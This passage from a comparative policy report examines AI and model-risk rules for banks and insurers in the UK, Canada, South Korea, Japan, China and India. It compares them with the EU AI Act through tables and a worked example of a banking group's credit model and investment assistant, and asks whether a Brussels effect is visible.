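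The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, takes an approach closer to the American guidance on model risk. Its *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024, sets out five principles on identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly. Like the American guidance, *SS1/23* is not binding, but the PRA expects banks to make an appropriate senior manager responsible for the whole framework, and that person can be held accountable if the bank fails to manage its models.

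The PRA does not define AI in these principles. It expects banks to manage the risks of AI techniques as part of managing models generally. Its definition of a model includes methods whose output is qualitative, so it covers language models more easily than the American definition does. When the Bank and the FCA consulted on AI in 2022, respondents advised them against writing a definition for the financial sector, largely because it could soon be out of date.

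The principles apply only to banks, building societies and the largest investment firms that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. They do not cover insurers, or a new bank that uses machine learning to choose borrowers but calculates its capital by the standard formula. The FCA's conduct rules still protect the customers of firms outside their scope.

The PRA has been adding detail within that scope. In October 2025 it discussed AI with the chief risk officers of 21 firms, including how to explain and validate machine-learning models (PRA, 2025). In April 2026 it brought the models that these banks use for stress tests under the same principles. *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* (Lagan, 2026) describes this as closing a gap that had existed since 2023. Breeden wrote that the Bank intended to build further on the principles during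 2026.

The Bank also looks at risks that no single firm can see. Breeden reported that the Bank was working with foreign counterparts to simulate AI trading agents and learn when they might all sell at once and worsen a crisis. Its Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the financial system as a whole, had found no sign that firms' use of generative or agentic AI threatened the system, but expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly.

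British law lets financial regulators impose rules directly on a shared supplier once the Treasury has designated it a "critical third party". The Treasury can do this if the supplier's failure could threaten financial stability. MPs wanted it to designate the main AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. It had designated no companies by December 2025, and in April it expected to make its first decisions that year.

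In her letter to the MPs, Breeden listed the Bank's work with the Financial Stability Board, the international association of insurance supervisors and the G7, but did not mention the EU AI Act. The PRA and the FCA, which by statute must also support the sector's international competitiveness, present their approach as applying British rules.

### Canada's wider definition of a model

Canada has no general AI statute. The government's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The main text for banks and insurers is *Guideline E-23*, which the federal supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published on 11 September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027.

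The 2017 version of Guideline E-23 applies only to institutions that take deposits, according to Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release updates for capital adequacy, model risk management*. The version replacing it covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and the branches of foreign banks. OSFI's 2023 draft also included private pension plans, but Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025) notes that OSFI dropped them.

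OSFI changed the definition of a model as well as the list of institutions covered. The old guideline covered only models that produce quantitative estimates. The new one covers any model that "processes input data to generate results", according to Deeth Williams Wall's *New guidance for AI models financial sector take effect May 2027*, and expressly includes AI and machine learning. Institutions complained during the consultation that this was too broad. OSFI replied, in a letter by its executive director Amar Munipalle, that it had kept the definition broad on purpose (Munipalle, in *Guideline E-23*). Institutions must identify their models and manage each in proportion to its risk rating.

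A bank's tool for summarising mortgage documents could therefore count as a model in Toronto, while the American guidance of April 2026 excludes it in New York. MAS also covers such tools, but in separate guidelines for AI. Under OSFI's method, a bank does not have to decide whether a statistical scorecard counts as AI, a question that had troubled the Singapore banks MAS reviewed. But validators must now apply the model risk cycle to text, which it does not suit.

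OSFI's definition of AI describes systems that vary in autonomy and in adaptiveness after deployment. That part of the definition, as reproduced in Deeth Williams Wall's *OSFI New E-23 Model Risk Management Guidelines* (2026), matches the OECD's wording. The EU's legislators also drew on the OECD, so the similarity between the Canadian and European definitions isn't evidence that OSFI copied the AI Act.

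E-23 does not prohibit any modelling technique. It is a guideline and lacks the force of a statute, but OSFI supervises institutions against it and can consider shortcomings when it assesses an institution's risk. Investment dealers and fund managers come mainly under provincial securities regulators, which published a notice in December 2024 on how existing securities law applies to AI.

### Korea's high-impact AI

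South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's Act, it applies across the economy, but much of it is about supporting the Korean AI industry. The Ministry of Science and ICT administers it.

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and that operate in a listed area. One listed area covers judgements or evaluations that significantly affect an individual's rights and obligations. The legislators gave recruitment and loan screening as examples but did not name insurance pricing, although the examples are not exhaustive.

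A company responsible for a high-impact system must tell users in advance that it relies on such AI. It must also run a risk management plan, provide for human supervision, protect users and keep records of these measures. As far as technically possible, it must be able to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them. The company should also try to assess the system's effect on basic rights, whereas the EU will require lenders to carry out an equivalent assessment.

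These duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. A bank that builds its own lending model and uses it to lend to the public seems to be such a company. A bank that buys a finished tool for its loan officers might argue that it only uses somebody else's product. That argument would not work under the EU's Act, which also places duties on deployers.

Parts of Korea's AI law are close to the EU AI Act. Both define an AI system as one that infers outputs such as predictions, recommendations and decisions, with varying autonomy and adaptability. Both list sensitive uses, require labels on some AI-generated content, add duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and apply to foreign companies.

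The differences matter at least as much to a lender. Korea's Act bans no practices, and it does not require a company to declare compliance or register a high-impact system in a public database before using it. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a tiny fraction of the EU's maximum for breaches of its high-risk duties. The government announced it would hold off on fines for at least a year.

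Officials have also read the category narrowly. When the Act came into force, the ministry pointed to highly automated vehicles as the systems that met the test, and it treated human involvement in a decision as a reason to exclude a system. A Korean credit model might therefore fall outside the category if a loan officer signs off on its decisions, whereas sign-off does not take a European model off the high-risk list. The statute names lending, but the number of lenders it affects will depend on how the ministry applies this test.

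People refused credit in Korea may get more help from an older law, the credit information statute. Since 2020 it has let them ask a financial company to explain an automated credit evaluation, submit information in their favour and request a new result. The Financial Services Commission, the main financial regulator, has also had a non-binding guideline on AI in finance since 2021.

### Japan's discussion paper

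Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) published its *AI Discussion Paper*, which has no legal force, in March 2025. It describes how financial firms were using conventional and generative AI, what problems they had met, and how existing laws might apply. The FSA saw little need to rush into new regulation because most of its rules already apply regardless of the technology.

The FSA also warned of the "risk of not taking on challenges". On this view, a bank that avoids AI out of caution may end up with worse services and weaker defences than its competitors. Hong Kong's HKMA also pushes banks to adopt AI, but the FSA made the risk of inaction a central theme of its first major paper on AI. This could lead firms to expect tolerance for honest mistakes, although the FSA did not suspend any rules.

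In June 2025 Japan's FSA opened a public-private forum to continue the discussion. The country's largest banks must already take account of the agency's 2021 principles for model risk management, which follow the same cycle as the American guidance.

Japan's national AI law, which Parliament passed in May 2025, adds little to what financial firms must do. It describes AI as technology that reproduces human abilities such as cognition, reasoning and judgement. It asks businesses to cooperate with government policy and sets no fines. Neither the FSA nor Parliament adopted the EU's list of high-risk uses.

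### China's rules for algorithms and generated content

Chinese financial firms must follow two sets of binding rules, one for technology in general and one for finance. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which supervises the internet, leads on the technology rules. Its provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations and forbid unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits. An online broker that ranks funds for each customer has to follow these provisions.

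China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that provide AI-generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They therefore cover a bank's customer chatbot but not an assistant that only employees use. The provider is responsible for the content, including its political acceptability. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures also cover false information, such as an interest rate invented by a chatbot, which concerns financial regulators elsewhere too. However, no other jurisdiction discussed here combines this with political control of content.

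China's 2021 privacy law also covers automated decisions. People can demand an explanation when such a decision greatly affects their rights, and can refuse decisions made by a machine alone. A loan applicant rejected by an algorithm could do both.

China's financial regulators have gradually added more specific duties. Under 2018 rules on asset management, a firm that uses AI to manage money has to report the main parameters of its model to its regulator. It also has to guard against many models behaving alike, and step in manually if herding disturbs the market. The Bank of England was still working on simulations of herding in 2026. Measures on internet lending from 2020 require banks to test, approve, monitor and retire their risk models. In December 2024 the National Financial Regulatory Administration told banks and insurers to explain how data affects AI decisions, monitor the results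 and have a plan for replacing an AI system if they need to withdraw it.

Most of these rules predate the EU's AI Act of 2024. They regulate a type of technology or a financial activity, whereas the EU classifies AI systems mainly by the risk of their use.

### India's short binding rule

In early 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, amended its regulations to make any firm it supervises solely responsible for the AI tools it uses, whether it built or bought them. That responsibility covers the security of investors' data, the tool's output and compliance with the law. FINRA and the FCA reach a similar result by interpreting general duties rather than adopting a specific rule. SEBI's rule leaves firms to work out their own testing and controls.

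In August 2025, a committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, recommended that supervisors tolerate a first or isolated AI error if the bank had proper safeguards in place. This would reward careful firms but offer little comfort to a customer harmed by the error. Banks cannot rely on the recommendation unless the central bank adopts it.

| Jurisdiction | Main instruments | Legal force | Definition of AI | Relation to the EU AI Act |
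|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Consumer Duty; senior managers regime; PRA model risk principles; FCA examples of good and poor practice | The first two are binding; the others are expectations and guidance | None for the sector | Breeden's 2026 letter does not mention it |
| Canada | OSFI Guideline E-23, from May 2027 | Supervisory expectation | OECD wording; AI counts as a kind of model | Shared OECD source |
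| South Korea | AI Basic Act, from January 2026 | Statute with low fines | Systems that infer outputs, with varying autonomy | Similar definition and list of uses; lighter duties |
| Japan | FSA discussion paper, 2025; AI law, 2025 | The paper is non-binding; the law has no fines | The law refers to human cognition, reasoning and judgement | Does not adopt its high-risk list |
| China | Algorithm and generative AI rules; financial regulators' measures | Mostly binding | Separate definitions for each technology | Most rules are older |
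| India | SEBI regulations, 2025 | Binding | Broad description of AI tools, including those for internal use | Rule on responsibility only; no risk categories |

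## Where do the rules agree, and where do they differ?

Regulators agree most on how a firm should manage its AI, and least on which systems need the strictest treatment. A bank that tests its models, makes a manager responsible for each one and checks its suppliers will meet much of what supervisors expect in any of the places covered so far. But one city may have detailed rules for the bank's credit model, and another for its investment chatbot.

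### Earlier comparisons

According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), the International Regulatory Strategy Group (IRSG), a British industry body, compared national approaches in January 2026 and found that most frameworks draw on the same principles, such as transparency, robustness and accountability, but apply them very differently. It contrasts the UK, which supervises outcomes, with the EU, which sets prescriptive rules. That contrast is right for credit scoring but weaker for investment advice, where EU firms also work mainly under general duties. IRSG also argues that existing regulation deals with AI's risks effectively. That argument deserves more caution than the comparison because IRSG's members would bear the cost of new rules.

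*Regulating AI in the financial sector* (2024), by Crisanto, Prenio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, found that most financial authorities had issued no AI rules specific to financial firms. Britain's conduct regulator and FINRA in the US still have none, but the Monetary Authority of Singapore now has AI guidelines for the whole sector.

Other comparisons sort countries by regulatory style, but such labels can go out of date quickly. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) puts Singapore's general AI framework of 2019 among approaches that enforce outcomes without detailed rules. The MAS Guidelines of 2026 would not fit there, since they call for an inventory and a materiality rating, which are processes rather than outcomes. Comparing the texts duty by duty avoids this problem.

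### The grid

The UK column combines the FCA's rules with the PRA's model risk principles. "None" means the text has no such rule, although another law may.

| | EU AI Act | SFC circular | MAS Guidelines | FINRA | UK | Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Systems that infer outputs, with varying autonomy | Generative language models only | Broad; includes generative AI and agents | None in the rules | None for finance | Close to the EU's |
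| Scope | All sectors; in finance, mainly consumer credit and life and health insurance | Licensed firms' regulated activities | All financial institutions | Member brokerage firms | FCA: retail business; PRA: banks with their own capital models | All sectors |
| Grading of risk | List in the law | One named high-risk use | Firm rates each system | None | PRA: firm sorts models into tiers | List in the law, then a test of impact |
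| Board accountability | Left to financial law | Senior management | Board and senior management | Chief executive certifies compliance processes yearly | Named senior managers | None |
| Inventory | Public register of high-risk systems | Not a core principle | All AI | None | PRA: all models | None |
| Validation | Provider assesses its own system | Before use, by separate staff where practicable | In proportion to materiality | Procedures should cover accuracy | PRA: independent | Risk management plan |
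| Human oversight | A competent person can override | A person reviews advice before the client sees it | In proportion to materiality | Supervision; firm chooses the method | No single rule | Yes, for high-impact AI |
| Explanation to customers | On request, after a significant decision | Notice that AI is in use and may be wrong | 2018 principles: ways to ask and appeal | Communications must be fair | Communications customers can understand | Advance notice; explanation where feasible |
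| Third-party models | Duties for both developer and user | Firm vets the supplier | Firm stays accountable | Firm stays responsible | Firm stays responsible | Duties for those who develop or offer AI |
| AI agents | No separate rules | No separate rules | Included; consultation on more guidance in 2027 | Suggested limits on access | Existing rules apply | No separate rules |
| Legal force | Statute | Non-binding | Non-binding | Binding rules; notices add nothing | Binding rules; non-binding AI examples and PRA principles | Statute |
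| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for breaching high-risk duties | None directly | None directly | No fixed limit; expulsion | No fixed limit; bans for managers | 30 million won |
| Dates | High-risk duties from December 2027 | November 2024 | October 2027 and October 2028 | Rules already apply; AI notice June 2024 | Consumer Duty July 2023; PRA principles May 2024 | January 2026; fines on hold for at least a year |

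### Which cells match

The EU and Korean definitions of AI are the closest match in wording. Elsewhere, similar words can cover different things. "Proportionate", for example, has two meanings in the MAS draft. *Consultation* (Genesan, 2026) bases how much of a framework an institution needs on its size and nature, how much it uses AI and the risk of its use cases. The firm then rates each system separately. A German lender has no such discretion over its credit model, which is high-risk whatever the lender's size.

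In substance, the rules agree most on responsibility. The SFC, MAS, FINRA and the British regulators all hold a firm responsible for a model it bought. They also expect managers to answer for AI, but in different ways. Britain does so through its senior managers regime, and Hong Kong and Singapore also expect firms to identify the managers in charge of core functions. In the US, the chief executive of a FINRA member certifies each year that the firm has processes for complying with the rules, but may not know anything about its language models.

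The details vary even here. According to Tan, MAS expects boards to set a clear risk appetite as part of overseeing AI. The American OCC, however, has told its examiners that banks do not need a separate risk appetite for AI.

Agreement on human oversight is more superficial. The EU's AI Act requires someone who can override a high-risk system, and the SFC wants someone to check each piece of investment advice. Both count as human oversight, but the EU's rule may take a few trained employees and the SFC's a whole department.

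The headings in the grid resemble those that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, proposed in June 2026. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists the FSB's 12 draft practices, which include board oversight, materiality assessment, data governance, explainability and human oversight. The Financial Stability Board (2026) describes them as "broadly compatible" with existing work by other standard-setting bodies. This shows that regulators share a common list of topics, but not that they are equally strict on each one.

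The grid exaggerates the difference in legal force between the EU and Korea and the other four. The SFC's circular and the MAS Guidelines are non-binding, but firms can be sanctioned for breaking the conduct rules behind them. Enforcement can't yet be compared, because the EU's high-risk duties and the MAS Guidelines do not apply yet and Korea is holding off on fines.

### Two systems in four cities

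Suppose a banking group launches two AI systems in Frankfurt, Hong Kong, Singapore and New York in January 2028. One is a machine-learning model it built to score consumer loan applicants. The other is an assistant, built on another company's language model, that suggests investments to retail clients. The group lends through a bank in each city, and its licensed brokers run the assistant in Hong Kong and New York. In each city, the systems serve only local customers.

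| System and city | Main rules | Before launch | Whom to tell | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model, Frankfurt | AI Act (high-risk); EU data protection law | Technical file, self-assessment, declaration, registration, rights impact assessment | EU database, supervising authority, applicants | AI Act: €15 million or 3% of turnover; data protection: €20 million or 4% |
| Credit model, Hong Kong | HKMA principles of 2019 | Test and document in proportion to risk | Customers | No set fine; supervisory pressure |
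| Credit model, Singapore | MAS Guidelines, Sections 3 and 4; 2018 principles | Inventory entry and materiality rating | Customers who ask | No direct fine; a worse risk assessment |
| Credit model, New York | Equal Credit Opportunity Act; federal model guidance if the bank is large | Validation, discrimination checks, a method for finding reasons | Refused applicants, generally within 30 days | Damages to applicants; regulators' penalties |
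| Assistant, Frankfurt | MiFID II; the AI Act's rule on chatbots | Suitability checks, testing, record-keeping | Clients: that it is AI, and why the advice suits them | MiFID II: ceilings of at least €5 million or up to 10% of turnover |
| Assistant, Hong Kong | SFC code of conduct; circular (high-risk use) | Accuracy validation, tests with rephrased questions, human reviewers | The SFC, if the change is significant; clients, repeatedly | HK$10 million or three times the profit, whichever is higher; loss of licence |
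| Assistant, Singapore | Financial Advisers Act; MAS Guidelines; 2018 guidelines on digital advice | Algorithm testing, inventory entry, rating | Clients: how the tool works and its limits | Damages to clients; action on the licence |
| Assistant, New York | SEC's Regulation Best Interest; FINRA Rules 3110 and 2210 | Written supervisory procedures; senior approval of some messages | Clients: key facts and conflicts of interest | Fines with no fixed limit; suspension or expulsion |

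Frankfurt is the only city where the group must file something about the credit model before launch. It must register the system in the EU database and send the results of its rights impact assessment to the supervising authority, by default the financial supervisor. If the group had launched the model in November 2027, it would have no high-risk duties until it significantly changed the design. Data protection law would still apply, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

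The New York bank can launch without filing, but it must write to applicants it refuses. Applicants can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a court can award an individual their actual losses plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In a class action, punitive damages are capped at the lower of $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth. For a large bank, these sums are far smaller than the EU's maximum fines. However, the AI Act gives rejected applicants no right to sue for damages, so American applicants depend less on a regulator to act.

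Hong Kong and Singapore have the lightest formal rules for the credit model. In Singapore, the group launches between the two MAS start dates, so MAS expects a materiality rating in January but not the full life cycle controls until October. A sensible bank would test the model properly anyway, because it would lose money on a bad one. That incentive is weaker where the model's errors hurt only rejected applicants.

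The four cities are more alike in how they regulate the assistant. In each, firms have a general duty to recommend only investments that suit the client or serve the client's interest, and the regulator has published a non-binding text on how such duties apply to AI. The main difference is that the SFC demands that a person check the output.

If the Hong Kong assistant produces 2,000 suggestions a day and a reviewer needs three minutes for each, meeting that demand takes 100 hours of review a day, or about 13 full-time reviewers. In the other three cities, the group could let the assistant answer clients directly and check a sample, provided its testing and supervision were good enough. Clients in Singapore might then get an answer in seconds while those in Hong Kong wait until the next morning.

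### What "high-risk" means in Brussels and Hong Kong

In the example, the AI Act classes the credit model as high-risk but not the investment assistant, and the SFC does the opposite. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that Europeans worry about borrowers and Hong Kong worries about investors.

The conclusion is at most half right. The SFC doesn't supervise consumer lending, so it could not have put the credit model in its high-risk category, whatever it thought of the risk. Hong Kong's position on credit models has to come from the HKMA, which supervises banks. The EU's legislators were writing rules for the whole economy and could have listed investment advice. They left it out, but MiFID II already covered it.

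A firm's largest possible fine could come from a system that the AI Act does not label high-risk. For a group with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the AI Act's maximum fine for the high-risk credit model is €600 million. Under MiFID II, the maximum for the assistant, which is not high-risk, could reach €2 billion. Supervisors rarely impose fines close to these limits, but a compliance officer who ranked the two systems by the AI Act's label alone would misjudge their legal exposure.

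The regulators also focus on different harms. The Commission's draft guidelines limit the EU's credit category to services people need for ordinary life, so the concern is that someone is wrongly denied a mortgage or a bank account. The SFC is concerned with clients who believe a wrong answer. According to Clifford Chance (2024), the SFC thinks that users may rely too much on "human-like" responses, and that easy access to language models makes firms more likely to deploy them without adequate safeguards.

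The firm's duties still differ between the two jurisdictions. Frankfurt requires the group to look for bias in the credit model's data, keep a technical file for ten years and register the system, and Hong Kong has no close equivalent. Hong Kong expects human review of the assistant's output, which no text in Frankfurt requires. These differences are poor evidence that Frankfurt thinks the assistant is safe or that Hong Kong thinks the credit model is.

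A single product could also fall into both categories. Suppose the assistant starts suggesting that clients borrow to invest, and estimates how much they can afford to repay. If the bank used that estimate to decide on an ordinary consumer loan, the assistant would probably become high-risk in Frankfurt too, because classification under the Commission's draft depends on all of a system's purposes. Adding a small feature could therefore trigger the full set of EU duties.

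### What the group can build once

The group can use much of the same paperwork in every city. A single inventory could work if each entry recorded the system's purpose, supplier, MAS materiality rating, EU and SFC risk categories, and where the group has approved its use. The group could also use one questionnaire for the language model's provider and one set of security tests. The SFC wants tests that rephrase the same question in several ways, and the results would also be useful evidence of accuracy for FINRA and MAS. The group would need to repeat these tests in German and Chinese, since a model can be reliable in one language and poor in another.

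The industry has tried to write a common framework. In early 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework and a shared lexicon of AI terms (U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*). The Cyber Risk Institute, a coalition of financial firms and trade associations, publishes the framework. According to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), more than 100 financial entities helped write it, and it cites the EU AI Act and the MAS guidelines.

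The framework has 230 control objectives, such as integrating AI laws into the firm's policies. A firm starts by answering a questionnaire about how it uses AI. A firm that has barely begun using AI would have to meet 21 objectives, while a group whose models make lending decisions would probably have to meet all 230. Each objective comes with five sample controls and four examples of evidence, so a compliance team can collect a document once and use it for several regulators.

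The framework is a useful starting point, but KPMG helped write it and sells services for applying it, so its enthusiasm should be treated with some caution. The references also go out of date. For example, KPMG lists SR 11-7, the American model risk guidance that regulators replaced in April 2026. No regulator has agreed that meeting the framework's 230 objectives satisfies its own rules.

Within the EU, too, complying with financial rules on cybersecurity does not automatically satisfy the AI Act, as Hogan Lovells notes. A bank can reuse its security tests as evidence, but it must still show separately that they meet the Act's requirements.

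A banking group that lends in both New York and Frankfurt could reuse some of its work on explaining credit decisions. A single program could calculate which factors lowered an applicant's score. In New York, the bank would give the main reasons, such as high card balances, in a refusal letter. In Frankfurt, the applicant could ask for an explanation, which would also have to describe the AI system's role in the decision. The group would still need a different letter for each city and local lawyers to check the wording.

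The credit model is the hardest thing to share across countries. American rules allow a statistically sound scoring system to use age, but not to count it against an applicant who is 62 or older. Even without that rule, a model trained on German borrowers may predict badly in Singapore, so each bank would at least need to validate the model locally and might need a different one.

The two banks can't use the same method to test for bias either. The Frankfurt bank may be able to use data on applicants' ethnicity, while the New York bank would generally have to estimate race from surnames and addresses. The two tests could give different results for equally biased models, so a better score in one city wouldn't prove that the model there is fairer.

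Some groups may follow the strictest rule everywhere because it is simpler to manage. This works well for records and testing, where the extra cost is modest. But applying the SFC's review to the assistant in all four cities would multiply the group's wage bill and make the assistant slower than clients want. A group would more likely offer an instant assistant in three cities and a slower one in Hong Kong, or leave Hong Kong out.

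## Has the EU AI Act shaped financial rules elsewhere?

The AI Act has had little visible influence on the rules that financial regulators outside the EU have written. Its influence is easier to see in a few general AI laws, especially South Korea's, which lists loan screening as a sensitive use of AI. What banks will choose to do is harder to judge because the Act's duties for credit scoring only begin in December 2027.

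When a banking group applies the strictest country's rule everywhere it operates, because one procedure is simpler than several, it spreads that rule without any government's help. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the European version of this the "Brussels effect", and argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can export its standards without using international institutions or seeking other countries' cooperation.

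### Bradford's five conditions

In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford gave five conditions for this kind of power.

- **Market size.** The market is so large and rich that few global companies can afford to leave it.
- **Regulatory capacity.** Its institutions have the expertise and powers to write rules and enforce them.
- **Strict rules.** A company that meets them will usually meet other countries' rules too.
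- **Targets that cannot move away.** Consumers stay where they are, while capital can leave if regulation becomes cumbersome.
- **Products that companies cannot easily split by market.** One version for the whole world makes more sense than a strict version for Europe and a looser one elsewhere.

The last condition explains why companies apply some EU rules worldwide and others only in Europe. Sometimes the obstacle to splitting is legal. For example, a global merger can't go ahead in one country and stay blocked in another. The obstacle can also be technical or financial. Some companies could split their products but don't want customers elsewhere to learn that Europeans get better protection.

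The EU's influence is de facto when companies apply its rules abroad by choice, and de jure when other governments pass similar laws. De facto influence can lead to de jure influence, because a company that already follows the EU rule worldwide may lobby its own government to impose it on local rivals.

Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns that people use the term "Brussels effect" loosely, and treats a law's direct reach beyond the EU's borders as a separate effect. A New York bank that follows the AI Act when it scores a resident of Lyon for credit is obeying a law that applies to it, so its conduct is not evidence that the Act has persuaded anyone.

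Even the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that is the usual example of the Brussels effect, has had uneven influence. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) compared how 525 popular websites treat visitors from different countries. About 28% showed cookie banners everywhere, while many others showed them mainly to visitors from the EU. Visits from Germany and Spain produced about half as many connections to tracking companies as visits from outside the EU. Many companies evidently found it easy to identify European visitors and protect only them.

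### Forecasts and later findings

Two years before legislators adopted the AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) made the best-known forecast of its influence abroad. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, they tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would probably lead companies to apply EU rules worldwide (a de facto effect) and other governments to adopt similar rules (a de jure effect). They expected the de facto effect for medical devices, for example, because proving that a device works is expensive and manufacturers tend to sell one product globally.

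They did not expect this for credit scoring. National or regional companies usually do the scoring, partly because the rules differ between countries. The exception would be if global vendors supplied the systems, or if customers came to see EU compliance as a sign of quality. The forecast didn't cover insurance pricing, which legislators later added to the high-risk list.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU AI Act to have a de facto effect abroad on software that manages workers, including hiring tools. A broker in Hong Kong might therefore encounter EU standards in its personnel software before it encounters them in its advice to clients.

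Alex Engler's 2022 Brookings analysis, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, predicted a limited Brussels effect. By 2025, most assessments were closer to Engler's view. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, expected the Act to be influential, but less so than the GDPR. Some countries lack the expertise to run such a system, and others prefer to develop their own. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence?* (2025) also found the effect less apparent than it had been for e-commerce and social media.

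*Burying the Brussels Effect*, a paper from the Washington think tank CEPA, found that few countries had copied the Act. At the time, Peru had passed similar laws, and Canada and Brazil were drafting them. Canada's bill has since lapsed, and Brazil's had not become law by July 2026. Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law, but it is a special case because treaties tie it closely to the EU's single market.

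Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast that China was more likely than the United States to adopt rules inspired by the EU also needs correcting. China has largely followed its own path, according to Almada, while American lawyers have described Colorado's 2024 AI law as influenced by the EU's approach.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, offers a different account of how regulators influence each other, called "experimentalist governance". Independent authorities face the same uncertain problem, watch each other's results and copy selectively, with nobody in charge. Financial regulators behave somewhat like this, as when MAS compared its banks' AI principles with Hong Kong and Dutch ones. But Crum's account is hard to disprove, because it allows for both convergence and lasting differences.

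### A credit model and an investment assistant

Bradford's conditions give different results for the banking group's two systems from the previous section, the consumer credit model and the investment assistant.

| Condition | Credit model | Investment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Yes, for a group that wants to lend in the EU | Yes, for a group that wants EU clients |
| Regulatory capacity | Partly; supervisors are experienced, but legislators postponed the duties because standards and national authorities weren't ready | Yes, through the supervisors who enforce MiFID II |
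| Strict rules | Mostly; the EU asks for the most documentation, but American applicants can sue under credit law | No; the assistant has no high-risk duties, and Hong Kong asks for more human review |
| Targets that cannot move away | Yes; most people borrow where they live | Partly; small savers stay, but wealthy clients can move their money |
| Products that are hard to split | No; lenders already use different models in different countries | Partly; the language model is shared, but disclosures and human checks can differ |

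The AI Act imposes few strict duties on the assistant, so there are few that could spread to other countries. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) is stricter and requires a person to check each piece of advice. That rule may not spread either, because Hong Kong is a much smaller market than the EU and a bank can confine the reviewers to its office there.

The credit model meets most of the conditions but not the one on splitting, because a bank can cheaply run different scoring models in different markets. It has to do much of that work anyway, since credit records, borrowers and anti-discrimination law differ from country to country. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out that the Act could encourage splitting, since it requires providers to consider where a system will be used. If supervisors read this as a demand for European training data, banks elsewhere would have little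 use for the resulting model.

A financial group can share paperwork across countries more easily than it can share models. Suppose a group has 12 credit models, three of them for EU borrowers, and the Act's documentation and testing take 400 hours a year for each model. Extending that work to the other nine would take 3,600 hours. If running two procedures takes 800 hours of extra training and checks, the group would save time by keeping them separate. But if local supervisors already expect most of the same work, the EU version might add only 50 hours per model, or 450 in all, and a single procedure would take less time. The EU's standard is therefore most likely to spread to countries whose supervisors already expect similar work.

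The assistant relies on a language model that is very expensive to train, so its developer has more reason to make one version for the world. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give the full documentation only to European customers. They also report the opposing argument that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so separate versions would be costly. But those measures concern severe risks such as cyberattacks, so they would do little to improve investment advice.

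Developers can also withhold a product from one market. According to Euronews (2026), the Centre for the Governance of AI studied 375 language models and found that 11% of advanced releases were delayed or blocked in Europe compared with the US, and that data protection rules were a main cause. A bank could therefore offer its newest assistant in New York but not in Frankfurt.

### Four signs of influence

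If the AI Act had shaped financial rules elsewhere, regulators might cite it, borrow its categories or wording, or change their plans when the EU changed its own. Financial firms might also apply its standards to customers outside Europe.

No financial regulator discussed here presents its text on AI as a version of the EU AI Act. Schwab and colleagues examined 101 legal and policy texts that bear on general-purpose AI, from 20 jurisdictions, and found only eight that refer to the Act or the law that amended it. The sample includes the EU, France and Germany, so the number from outside the EU is probably smaller. The American industry framework that cites the Act does so to help firms compare requirements.

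Similar categories and wording are evidence of the AI Act's influence only if the other regulator would have been unlikely to write the same thing without the Act. Canada's definition of AI doesn't meet this standard, because both it and the EU's follow the OECD's. Neither does an expectation in Singapore that banks keep an inventory of models, because American bank supervisors already expected this in 2011. The Act may still have had some influence, for example if a Canadian official preferred the OECD's definition because the EU had adopted it, but we can't tell that from the text.

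Adoption of the Act's more distinctive features would be better evidence of its influence. These include its public register of high-risk systems, declaration of compliance, assessment of effects on fundamental rights, and pairing of consumer credit with life and health insurance. None of these is among the main demands of the SFC, MAS, FINRA, the British regulators or Canada's OSFI. The SFC and the EU both use the term "high-risk" but apply it to different things. The 2024 version of Colorado's law came closer to the Act, but it was a general AI law passed by a legislature, not a financial regulator's text.

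The first AI principles for finance in Singapore and Hong Kong came before the Act, so they could not have copied it. The SFC's circular and the MAS Guidelines came after the Act, but also after ChatGPT, which gave regulators everywhere a reason to write about language models. MAS based its draft on its 2024 review of major banks and on talks with firms, according to Fintech News Singapore's *MAS AI Risk Management Guidelines*.

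The EU's postponement is a better test of the Act's influence. A regulator following the EU might have slowed down in July 2026, when the EU postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months, but MAS issued its final Guidelines about ten weeks later. MAS gave firms an extra year for some sections, probably because they needed more time to build controls rather than because of the delay in Europe.

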